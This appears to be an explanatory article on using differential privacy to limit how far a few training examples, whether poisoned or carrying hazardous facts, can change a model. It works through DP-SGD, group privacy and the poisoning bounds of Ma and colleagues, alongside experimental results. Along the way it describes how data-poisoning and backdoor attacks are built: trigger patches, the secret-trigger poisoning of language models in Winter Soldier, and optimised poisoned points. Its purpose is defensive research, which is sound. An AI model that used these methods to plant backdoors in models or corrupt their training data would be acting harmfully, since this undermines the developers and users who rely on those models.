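# Limiting the influence of small parts of the training data as a safety measure for AI models

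## How training can limit what a few examples do to a model

A computation on many people's data is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) traces the idea to Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's discovery that anyone who receives enough approximate statistics about a dataset can reconstruct almost all of it. Removing names from records had already proved poor protection. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith gave differential privacy its present form in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and machine-learning researchers use it to train models on sensitive text or images without exposing the people in them.

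This privacy property also interests people who work on AI safety, because a training procedure that has it hardly responds to any single record, including one that an attacker wrote or one that contains a dangerous fact. The safety benefit depends on how many such records there are and how much capability a developer will give up.

### Ordinary training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), training starts from random values and improves them in small steps. At each step, the program draws a random batch of examples and uses a loss function to measure how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. Each example has a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, which points in the direction that would raise the loss on that example fastest. The program averages the gradients over the batch and moves the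 parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

Nothing in the procedure limits how much influence one example can have. An example that the model already handles well has a small gradient, but one that it gets badly wrong can have a gradient large enough to dominate the average. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that there is "no a priori bound" on a gradient's size. Models often get unusual examples wrong, so these examples can have the most influence, at least until the model has fitted them. Large networks can also store fine details of individual examples alongside the general patterns.

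### Three ways a few examples can do harm

Developers of large models collect most of their training data, largely from the web. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that this is strange by the standards of computer security, which normally tries to keep outsiders away from a system. An outsider can try to add to the training data by putting up a web page for a crawler to find.

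Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what the model does. One early target was SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled email. An attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, such as "meeting" or "invoice", so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to discard its owner's real mail. Damage that broad usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. Other poisoning attacks change a model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these "notoriously challenging to defend against" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

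A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Suppose someone adds a small yellow square to a few hundred photographs of cats and labels them "dog". A classifier trained on them may still classify ordinary cats correctly but classify any cat with a yellow square as a dog. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. If 940 out of 1,000 cats with the square are classified as dogs, the rate is 94 percent.

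Hazardous facts can get into training data without an attacker putting them there. These facts would materially help someone cause serious harm, and a developer does not want a model to know them. As a harmless analogy, suppose a former employee once posted a bakery's secret recipe on a forum. A model trained on that post may be able to give the recipe to anyone who asks. A model could learn a rare technical detail about a weapon the same way.

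Cleaning the data by finding and deleting bad examples assumes that they look different from good ones. NIST reports that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text, so a search for them would have found nothing. They did this by poisoning less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, the word fragments that such models read.

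A limit on influence applies to every example alike, so nobody has to identify the bad ones. However, it also applies to rare facts that are harmless and useful. On one set of questions in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy, scored 43.2 percent for factual accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B.

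### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra example. Let M be a training procedure that uses randomness, so that two runs on the same data can produce different models. Let S be any set of possible models, for instance all those that call a cat with a yellow square a dog. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

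Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold when D and D′ are swapped. Some authors instead compare datasets in which one example replaces another, and Vadhan shows that this changes the distance between two datasets by at most a factor of two.

Epsilon limits how much one example can multiply the probability of a training outcome. The maximum factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 7.4 at ε = 2. Suppose training on clean photographs produces a model with the yellow-square quirk by chance once in 10,000 runs. With ε = 1, adding one poisoned photograph can raise that to at most 2.7 runs in 10,000, plus delta.

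Delta allows for cases in which the epsilon limit fails. Vadhan interprets it as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure, and it has to be tiny. For example, a procedure could toss a coin and, on heads, publish one randomly chosen record from a dataset of n records. This is clearly not private, but it satisfies the definition with a delta of 1/(2n), which is one in two million for a dataset of a million records. Abadi and colleagues therefore want delta to be smaller than 1/n.

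Two features of the definition matter when there is an attacker. First, the inequality holds whatever the other training examples are, and Abadi and colleagues explicitly allow for an adversary who controls some or even all of them. Second, Vadhan proves that no one can weaken the guarantee by processing a private output, provided they do not go back to the original data. So if one poisoned photograph can hardly change which model training produces, it can hardly change how that model treats cats with yellow squares.

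The definition permits learning from the data as a whole. In Vadhan's example, a private study may find that smoking is associated with lung cancer. Anyone who knows that you smoke can then infer that you are more likely to get the disease, whether or not you took part in the study. Similarly, even if a private model has not learned a hazardous fact from the one page that states it, the model might still infer that fact from ordinary chemistry in the rest of its data.

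### What counts as one example

Every differential privacy guarantee has a unit of protection, the piece of data whose addition or removal the inequality covers. The unit can be a photograph, a document, or all the data from one user. Two models with the same epsilon and delta can offer very different protection if their units differ.

Choosing which unit of data to protect is awkward for language models, because developers split long documents and pack short ones together before training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens as its unit and counts two copies of the same sequence as two units. As a result, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement of the model, it essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that protecting each user would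 be better where data maps clearly onto users.

The natural unit for a guarantee against poisoning is whatever an attacker can easily produce. If someone posts one long document and the developer splits it into ten sequences, that person has changed ten sequences, so a guarantee for single sequences protects against them much less than it seems to.

### DP-SGD, step by step

One could train a model in the ordinary way and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful, tight estimate of how much those parameters depend on one example. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, controls influence at every step of training instead. (Partition aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, limits influence by another route.)

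The program starts each training step by drawing a random sample, including each example independently with the same small probability. It then computes a separate gradient for each example in the sample. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program clips it by scaling it down to length C without changing its direction.

Imagine a model with only two parameters and a sample of three examples, with C set to 1.

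| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.81 | (0.8, 0.1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.67 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| C | (−6, 8) | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−4.6, 8.4) | | (0.8, 1.2) |

Examples A and B both contribute a positive first number. In the unclipped sum, example C outweighs them and makes the first number negative. After clipping, C still affects the sum, but the first number stays positive.

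The program then adds noise to the sum. For each parameter, it draws a random number from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the noise scale σ times the clipping limit. Suppose σ = 1 and the draws are −0.5 and 0.4. The noisy sum is (0.3, 1.6), and dividing by the sample size of three gives (0.1, 0.53). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.01, −0.053).

Clipping and noise depend on each other. Without example C, the clipped sum would have been (1.4, 0.4), which is exactly 1 away from (0.8, 1.2). Clipping would have kept that distance to at most 1 whatever example C contained. Because the largest possible shift is known in advance, the program can scale the noise to match it, which makes it hard to tell from the noisy sum whether example C was included.

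Engineers often clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip the average gradient, which does not limit each example's influence. Here the average of the raw gradients is (−1.53, 2.8). Shrinking it to length 1 gives (−0.48, 0.88), which points in almost the same direction as example C's gradient alone.

With three examples, the noise is about as large as the signal. Real samples are much bigger, but the amount of noise in the sum does not grow with them. In a sample of 600, the size Abadi and colleagues used for images of handwritten digits, 500 examples that push in the same direction can move the sum by up to 500 clipping lengths. A single odd example can move it by at most one clipping length, while the noise has a standard deviation of perhaps four. So the model learns what many examples have in common, while the noise hides much of what appears in only one.

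If the clipping limit is too low, the sum of the clipped gradients may point in a direction far from the true gradient's, but a higher limit requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting the limit to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

Each training step loses some privacy, and the losses add up over thousands of steps. Much of the 2016 paper is about calculating the total. For 10,000 steps that each sample 1 percent of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem of the time gave ε = 9.34, while the paper's new method gave ε = 1.26. This lowered the proven limit on how much one example could change the probability of an outcome from a factor of about 11,400 to a factor of 3.5, without changing the training or the noise.

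Private training lowered accuracy in early experiments. On the handwritten digits, a network trained without privacy reached 98.3 percent, while private versions reached 97, 95 and 90 percent at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from about 80 percent without privacy to 73 percent at ε = 8 and 67 percent at ε = 2, even though part of the network had already been trained on other images that the experimenters treated as public.

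### When more than one unit changes

An attacker who can plant one document can usually plant several. For k changed units, a procedure that is (ε, δ)-differentially private still gives a guarantee, with weaker numbers:

- epsilon becomes kε;
- delta becomes δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy, and *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states it in this form for any choice of unit. Vadhan's proof changes the units one at a time. The first change can multiply a probability by e^ε and add δ. The second can multiply that whole result, including the first δ, by e^ε and add another δ. After k changes, the original probability has been multiplied by e^(kε), and the added terms total δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The geometric series in parentheses sums to the fraction above.

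The decay is fast because the factors multiply. The next table assumes ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and an outcome, such as a working backdoor, that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on clean data.

| Changed units | Factor e^(kε) | New delta | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 30% |
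| 10 | 22,026 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.995% |
| 24 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 | 100% |

At ten units the inequality gives a bound above 100 percent. Applying it to the opposite event, that the backdoor fails, lowers the bound to 99.995 percent, which is still almost no protection. At 24 units the new delta alone is greater than 1, so the guarantee no longer limits anything. Vadhan puts the general limit at about ln(1/δ)/ε units, which here is 23.

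Some of this decay is real, because ten poisoned examples that all push the same way can move the clipped sum ten times as far as one can, while the noise stays the same. The rest arises because the rule has to cover every procedure that satisfies the definition, including some that behave worse than Gaussian noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that no pair of epsilon and delta can describe exactly what happens to a group. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) uses a related measure of privacy loss and proves that this loss grows with the square of k, a bound that Gaussian noise attains exactly.

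An exact calculation can give a much tighter limit than the general rule. Consider a single sum with just enough Gaussian noise to meet ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. One unit can shift the sum by about 0.17 standard deviations, and ten units by 1.7. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 lies 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. Ten units can reduce that distance to 2.0, which raises the probability to about 2 percent, while the general rule allows almost any probability. With thirty units, though, even the exact calculation allows more than 90 percent. Exact calculations can show that a guarantee holds against more poisoned units, but they cannot extend a guarantee for one unit to hundreds.

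### Limits, deletion and measurement

Deleting known data from a model is a different task, called machine unlearning. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the data, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the parameters to cancel the data's influence. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) notes that erasing even one data point may mean retraining from scratch. Retraining removes the data's influence completely, but the developer needs a list of what to delete, and a poisoned document missing from the list keeps its full effect. Differential privacy needs no list because it limits the influence of every small subset. However, it leaves each subset some influence, including subsets the developer would rather delete.

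A proven bound also covers every attack up to a given size, including attacks that no one has thought of yet, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Experimental results call for caution because, as NIST reports, one group of researchers got around 13 published defences against a related kind of attack, which alters a model's inputs after training. Proofs assume the worst case at every step, so the true effect of a few examples may be far smaller than the bound. The 2020 census release had an epsilon of 19.61, which allows one unit to multiply a probability by about 330 million, so anyone who relies on such a release is relying on more than the proven bound.

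Auditing gives a lower bound on the true epsilon. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses the group privacy inequality in reverse to find this bound. An auditor trains many models with k planted examples and many without, then compares how often a telltale result appears in each group. Suppose k = 1, δ = 0, and the result appears in 80 percent of the models with the planted example and 40 percent of those without. The planted example doubles the probability of the result, so epsilon must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The absence of the result gives a higher lower bound. Its probability falls from 60 percent to 20 percent, a factor of three, so epsilon must be at least ln 3, or about 1.10. If the proof guarantees an epsilon of 4, the true value lies between 1.10 and 4, and a better audit might narrow that range.

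The same kind of gap appears with poisoning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a limit on what an attacker can achieve and also tests attacks on differentially private models. The attacks achieved less than the proven limit allows, which could mean that the limit is loose or that stronger attacks exist.

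## The 2019 proof that private learners resist a few poisoned examples

Group privacy limits how much k changed examples can raise the probability of one particular outcome. Many attackers have goals that are a matter of degree, such as making the errors on a certain kind of patient as large as possible. In 2019, Ma and colleagues extended the limit to any attack whose success can be measured as a number. A 2017 blog post, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, had already made the basic argument that someone who controls a single input cannot do much to a private algorithm. It also raised the objection that the attacker decides how many inputs to control.

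### The attacker and the attack cost

The attacker in the proof knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise values the algorithm will draw. The attacker can alter, add or delete up to k examples in total.

A cost function C gives every possible model a number, and the attacker wants that number to be low. Ma and colleagues give three examples:

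- To push the model towards particular parameters, the cost is half the squared distance from them.
- To make the model give chosen answers on chosen inputs, the cost is its average loss when one treats those answers as correct.
- To make the model do badly on chosen inputs, the cost is minus its average loss on the true answers.

Because training is random, the attacker can choose the data but not the resulting model. The proof therefore averages the cost C over this randomness, giving J(D) = E[C(M(D))], where M(D) is the model that the learner M produces from dataset D. The attacker looks for a poisoned dataset D′, at most k changes away from D, that minimizes J(D′).

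### The proof

Suppose the learner is ε-differentially private with delta equal to zero, which researchers call pure differential privacy. Then for every D′ within k changes of D,

- J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) if the cost is never negative;
- J(D′) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D) if the cost is never positive.

The proof starts with a single change and a cost that is never negative. The average of such a quantity equals the area under the curve that shows how often it exceeds each threshold a:

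J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da.

For instance, if the cost can only be 0, 1 or 2, its average is the probability that it is at least 1 plus the probability that it is 2.

Now fix one threshold. The models whose cost exceeds it form a set, and the definition of differential privacy covers every set of models. So

Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D′)) > a].

This holds at every threshold, so it also holds for the areas under the two curves. That gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′), or J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D). One changed example therefore cannot greatly reduce the probability of outcomes the attacker dislikes.

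The bound for k changes comes from applying the same inequality one change at a time, as in the proof of group privacy. Each change can shrink the average cost by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes can shrink it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The proof for costs that are never positive is the same, except that it limits how much more likely the attacker's preferred outcomes can become.

The proof doesn't depend on the model, the data or the method of attack, so it applies to neural networks as well as spam filters, provided the training procedure is private.

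### What clean training already makes likely

The same attack can have more than one reasonable score, and the theorem gives a limit for each. The yellow-square backdoor from earlier is an example, with its 1 in 10,000 chance on clean data, ε = 1 and one planted photograph.

If a model scores 1 when the backdoor fails and 0 when it works, the average score on clean data is 0.9999. The theorem keeps that average at or above about 0.37 after poisoning, so the backdoor could work in up to about 63 percent of runs. If a model instead scores −1 when the backdoor works and 0 when it fails, the theorem gives a limit of 2.7 runs out of 10,000, the same limit that follows directly from the definition. Both limits are correct, so an analyst can use the lower one.

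The limit is low only if the backdoor is very rare to begin with. The next table shows the better of the two limits for ε = 0.1.

| Probability on clean data | Highest probability after 5 changes | Highest probability after 24 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 92% |
| 30% | 49% | 94% |

The theorem gives strong protection against an arbitrary trigger like this one, because clean training almost never teaches a classifier that yellow squares mean dogs. An email that the spam filter already lets through in three out of ten training runs is a much easier target, because the attacker needs only a modest increase in that rate, which the theorem allows. If clean training nearly always produces the harmful outcome, the theorem offers no protection, because it only limits how much the distributions over models from clean and poisoned training can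 differ, regardless of whether either is good.

A developer also usually trains one model and keeps it. The theorem limits the chance that this model turns out badly, but it cannot tell the developer whether it did. (Certificates for single predictions address a question closer to that one.)

### How many examples an attacker needs

To cut a non-negative cost to 1/τ of its clean value, the attacker needs e^(−kε) to be no larger than 1/τ. Taking logarithms gives

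k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ,

rounded up to a whole number. For a tenfold cut, ln τ is about 2.303. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives 23.03, so the attacker must change at least 24 examples. With ε = 2 it gives 1.15, and two examples may be enough. With ε = 8 the theorem cannot rule out a tenfold cut from a single example.

These counts treat a replacement as a single change. If a developer's epsilon refers to adding or removing an example, 12 replacements may count as 24 changes.

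The formula does not include the size of the dataset. Twenty-four examples are 7.6 percent of a dataset of 317 but 0.0024 percent of a dataset of a million. More data can still help indirectly, because a fixed amount of noise matters less in a larger sum. A developer with more data can often use a smaller epsilon at the same accuracy, which raises the number of changes the theorem covers.

*Differential privacy and data poisoning* uses Netflix's film ratings to consider when it is reasonable to expect few poisoned units. About 500,000 users had given 100 million ratings to 20,000 films, an average of 5,000 per film. If 1 percent of the users were malicious, they could match the number of honest ratings for an average film, and a system that learns from ratings could hardly ignore them. But differential privacy at the level of users would limit the damage from a lone user who gives bad ratings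 to every film but one. The post suggests leaving large groups to other defences, such as looking for odd patterns in how people create accounts.

### When delta is above zero

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, so its guarantee has a delta above zero. The inequality at each threshold then gains an extra δ. Adding δ over an unlimited range of thresholds would give infinity, so Ma and colleagues assume that the cost never exceeds some maximum, B. For one change, the limit becomes

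J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(D) − Bδ).

Applying this k times gives

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + A) − A, where A = Bδ/(e^ε − 1).

The subtracted A changes what happens as k grows. Under pure differential privacy, the limit on the attacker's cost shrinks but never reaches zero, because any outcome that is possible with clean data remains possible with every poisoned dataset. With delta above zero, one change can make an outcome of probability δ disappear completely, and further changes can remove likelier outcomes. The limit reaches zero once k is at least

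(1/ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) · J(D)/(Bδ)).

Suppose the maximum cost is 1, the clean cost is 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The limit reaches zero at 86 changes with ε = 0.1 and at seven with ε = 2. δ has little effect before that point, so with ε = 0.1 an attacker still needs at least 24 changes to cut the cost tenfold.

A limit of zero means only that the theorem cannot rule out a perfect attack. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD gives every region of parameter space some probability, so an attack could not reduce a positive average cost to exactly zero, but it could get close enough that the difference would not matter.

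### Attacks on two private learners

Ma and colleagues then built attacks on two older methods of training private models to see how close a real attacker could get to the limit. Output perturbation trains a model in the usual way, then adds noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this for neural networks, but it works for some simpler models because one can calculate how far a single example can move their parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss function before training and then finds the parameters that minimise the total.

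The attacks use gradient descent on the training data. At each step, the attacker draws some noise, trains a model, calculates how a small shift in each poisoned example would change the attack's objective, and moves the examples in the direction that improves it. The attacker then pulls the examples back into the normal range so that they do not stand out.

The attacker also has to choose which k examples to alter. A quick method picks the examples with the largest initial effect on the attacker's objective. A slower one allows changes to every example, with a penalty for large changes, and picks those that changed most. The slower method, aimed at the private learner itself rather than a noise-free copy, generally worked best.

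One experiment used 317 artificial points scattered over a disc, with a diagonal line separating two classes. The learner was logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs the features and outputs a probability. It was trained by objective perturbation with ε = 0.1. In the attacker's evaluation points, a vertical line separated the classes instead. Lower costs in the table mean better attacks.

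| Attacker's goal | Cost with 10 points changed | Cost with all 317 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors on the evaluation points | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| The evaluation labels | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameters close to a target | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Changing ten points did not reduce the costs much, although under the theorem a non-negative cost could have fallen to 37 percent of its clean value. With all 317 points changed, it could have fallen to about two parts in 100 trillion, but the distance cost was still 1.20. Some of the remaining cost comes from the noise, which scatters the parameters however well the attacker places the data.

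The first of two experiments on real data used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients to train a private classifier, with ε = 0.1, to detect abnormal vertebrae. The attacker picked ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae and tried to make the model classify them as normal. By altering up to 100 records, nearly a third of the data, the attacker brought the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the value for a model that gives the two labels even odds. The attack worked against both kinds of private training.

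The other dataset described 1,598 red wines. A private ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a number, estimated their quality with ε = 1. The attacker tried to make the model rate the worst wine as excellent, and got substantially closer to this goal by changing the entries for 100 wines, or 6.3 percent of the data.

Throughout the tests, there was a gap between what the attacks achieved and what the theorem allows. It narrowed on the artificial data when Ma and colleagues kept 100 changed points and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. However, these comparisons reveal little about how tight the theorem is where it gives useful protection. At ε = 0.1, the theorem already allows 100 changes to reduce a cost by a factor of 22,000. A developer would care more about five or ten changes, but the main series of tests started at 20.

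### Comparing private models with ordinary ones

The theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data, but a developer deciding whether to use private training wants to compare it with ordinary training. A learner that ignores its data and outputs random parameters has an epsilon of zero and resists every poisoning attack, but it is useless.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) compared private training with ordinary training in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* They used a slightly modified version of Ma and colleagues' artificial data, and the handwritten digits 3 and 5. For each of 100 test points, they replaced five training examples with mislabeled copies of that point. They measured vulnerability on a scale where 0 means the private model does as well on the test point as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 means it does as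 badly as an ordinary model trained on poisoned data.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.5 | 100% | 92.0% | 4.32 |
| Artificial | 1 | 100% | 95.7% | 2.00 |
| Artificial | 2 | 100% | 97.5% | 1.16 |
| Digits | 0.5 | 100% | 91.4% | 27.28 |
| Digits | 1 | 100% | 94.9% | 16.52 |
| Digits | 2 | 100% | 97.2% | 9.23 |

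Every median is above 1, so the private models typically did worse on the targets than undefended ones. Stricter privacy made the result worse. The points that were easiest to poison were also the ones that private models most often misclassified even without poison. The correlation between the effect of poisoning and the private models' accuracy was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on the digits.

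These results are consistent with the theorem, as Oprea and Jagielski note. Their scale counts any harm to the target, whether from the attacker or the noise. On the digits, five bad examples did little harm to an ordinary model, so the scale divides the private model's extra loss by a small number. A value of 27 therefore does not mean that the attacker became 27 times as effective.

The source of the harm matters more for some attacks than for others. An attacker who only wants a 3 to be read as a 5 benefits just as much if noise causes the mistake. Noise is much less likely to create a backdoor that produces one particular response to one particular trigger. The five-copy test does not measure protection against such backdoors.

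Oprea and Jagielski suspected that clipping, rather than the privacy guarantee, explained much of the success others had reported for DP-SGD. They trained on the digits with clipping but no noise, and at one clipping limit the model was less vulnerable than an ordinary one in 60 percent of cases.

### Robust statistics and privacy

The theorem does not guarantee that the private learner is accurate on clean data. Researchers have provided this guarantee for simpler tasks by using robust statistics, an older field. Since the 1960s, statisticians in this field have looked for estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are wrong.

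The mean is the standard example of a fragile estimate, because one extreme value can move it any distance. The median barely moves as long as plenty of data lie near the middle. This insensitivity to single values closely resembles differential privacy, and Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, used the similarity to turn several robust estimates into private ones. They covered the median, the trimmed mean (which discards the extremes), the interquartile range and linear regression.

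A robust estimate is not automatically private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy must hold for every possible dataset, while robustness usually assumes that the good data come from a well-behaved distribution. Privacy must hide ordinary data points as well as outliers. For example, the median of 501 zeros and 500 ones is 0, but changing one zero to a one makes it 1.

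Dwork and Lei handled such cases with a method called Propose-Test-Release. For the median, the algorithm divides the number line into narrow bins and counts how many data points would have to change to move the median out of its bin. It adds noise to this count, and if the noisy count is too small, it repeats the test with shifted bins. If that test also fails, it returns no answer. Otherwise, it releases the median with added noise about as large as the width of a bin. The algorithm almost always gives an accurate answer on data from a well-behaved distribution, but it would usually return no answer on the zeros and ones.

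Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) asked in *Privacy Induces Robustness* when a private algorithm is automatically robust. If an algorithm gives a bad answer on clean data with only a small probability β, group privacy implies that it stays fairly reliable after a number of changes to the data proportional to ln(1/β)/ε, provided δ is small enough.

The reliability required on clean data rises quickly with the number of changed examples. Suppose an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, trains on 10,000 examples, and fails on clean data 1 percent of the time. Changing 23 examples can raise its failure rate to at most 10 percent. To guarantee that 1,000 changes raise the failure rate to no more than its square root, the algorithm could fail on clean data only about once in 10⁸⁷ runs. Engineers normally make a randomized algorithm more reliable by running it repeatedly, but each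 run on the same data weakens the privacy guarantee.

Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private methods for many basic statistical problems nevertheless have extremely small failure probabilities, which makes them robust to a constant fraction of bad data. Many of these methods are too slow to run on large problems.

The same link shows that private algorithms with strong guarantees can need much more data. Suppose a statistician wants to test whether d measurements, drawn from a normal distribution, are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The number of samples needed ordinarily grows in proportion to d. Earlier work had shown that it grows with d² if a constant fraction of the samples may be corrupt. Georgiev and Hopkins conclude that private tests with a sufficiently small failure probability also need on the order of d² samples.

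*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gave a general recipe for the opposite direction, turning a robust estimator into a private one. For each candidate answer, the method counts how many data points would have to change before the robust estimator gave something close to it. It then chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × count). The choice is private because one person's data can alter any count by at most 1. Because the estimator is robust, answers far from the truth have large counts and are unlikely to be chosen. At ε = 0.1, a candidate that needs 200 more changes than the best one is e^(−20) times as likely to be chosen, or about two billionths.

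The recipe gives private estimates of means, covariances and regression coefficients with close to the best possible accuracy. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with known covariance, the required number of samples is roughly

d/α² + d/(αε) + d · ln(R)/ε,

where α is the permitted error and R is a limit, set in advance, on how far the mean can be from zero. The first term is the usual cost of estimating a mean, and the other two are the cost of privacy.

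Following the recipe literally requires searching an enormous number of altered datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found shortcuts that run in polynomial time for estimating the mean and covariance of normal distributions. They also point out that the general recipe requires more data than necessary to estimate a mean when only the largest error in any one coordinate matters.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found the same recipe and combined it with the fact that private algorithms are robust. They proved that when estimating one number, or any small, fixed number of quantities, the lowest possible error under ε-differential privacy matches the lowest possible error with about 1/ε corrupt examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. In d dimensions, their two limits can differ by a factor of about d. A later overview, *The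 Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), regards the link as probably fundamental but says much remains to be explored.

### Why the statistical results do not carry over to neural networks

The part of these proofs that relies only on the definition of privacy applies to a network trained with DP-SGD. However, the statistical papers combine it with a proof that bad outcomes are extremely rare on clean data, and no comparable proof exists for large neural networks. A developer can measure how often a network errs on test questions, but can't run enough experiments to show that training goes wrong less than once in a billion runs when each run may cost millions of dollars.

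Delta also limits how many changed examples the guarantee covers. Georgiev and Hopkins require delta to be exponentially small in the number of examples for the algorithm to withstand corruption of a constant fraction of them, but developers usually choose something like 10⁻¹⁰. With that delta and ε = 2, the part of Georgiev and Hopkins's formula that involves delta allows around a dozen changes, however reliable the training is.

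Going in the opposite direction, from robustness to privacy, gets harder as the number of parameters grows. The theorem of Asi and colleagues starts from an estimator that stays accurate when a fraction of the examples, roughly 2d/(nε) times a logarithmic factor, is corrupt. Even ignoring the logarithmic factor, a model with a billion parameters, ten billion training examples and ε = 2 would need an estimator that tolerates the corruption of one example in ten. The method would also have to count how many examples must change to produce each possible network, which would mean retraining the network on a vast number of altered datasets.

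Estimating a mean also has a different goal from training a neural network. A normal distribution has one true mean, so distance from it is a sensible measure of error. Distance between parameters is less suitable for networks, because two networks can behave almost identically even if their parameters are very different, and a small difference in parameters can change how a network responds to an input containing the attacker's trigger.

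## Tests of private training against poisoning in small classifiers

With the settings developers usually choose, DP-SGD's formal guarantee covers at most a few dozen poisoned examples, and an attacker can often plant hundreds. Only experiments can show whether DP-SGD still helps against more examples than the guarantee covers.

Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments between 2018 and 2023, on models that classify handwritten digits, small photographs or short texts. The experiments are now dated, since the largest network was BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters. Most of them found that private training weakens attacks, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, but researchers disagree about why, which matters to developers. If clipping alone weakens the attacks, the noise lowers accuracy without adding protection against poisoning. If private models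 resist poisoning only because they learn less of everything, a smaller model or a shorter training run might work just as well.

### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, first measured how poisoned examples affect gradients. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one test they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of the blends to the training data. The blends had larger gradients than clean pictures, and these gradients pointed partly in the opposite direction to the clean ones.

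In another test they put a white square in the corner of 1 percent of the pictures and labelled them all "coat". The gradients from these pictures were also longer at first, but the difference faded as the network learned to associate the square with the label. A backdoor like this adds a new pattern without contradicting the old ones, so the clean data do little to correct it.

Hong and colleagues define gradient shaping as any defence that limits the length of gradients and reduces the differences in their direction. DP-SGD does both, since clipping limits the length and added noise makes the directions less distinct. Hong and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy rather than privacy, and many of their settings used too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

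The first tests used attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. A logistic regression model was trained on 10,800 pictures to tell dresses from coats, and the attacker added up to 40 percent as many poisoned pictures. Ordinary pictures with flipped labels lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 2.8 percent. Clipping reduced the drop to 1.1 percent, but adding noise made it larger again.

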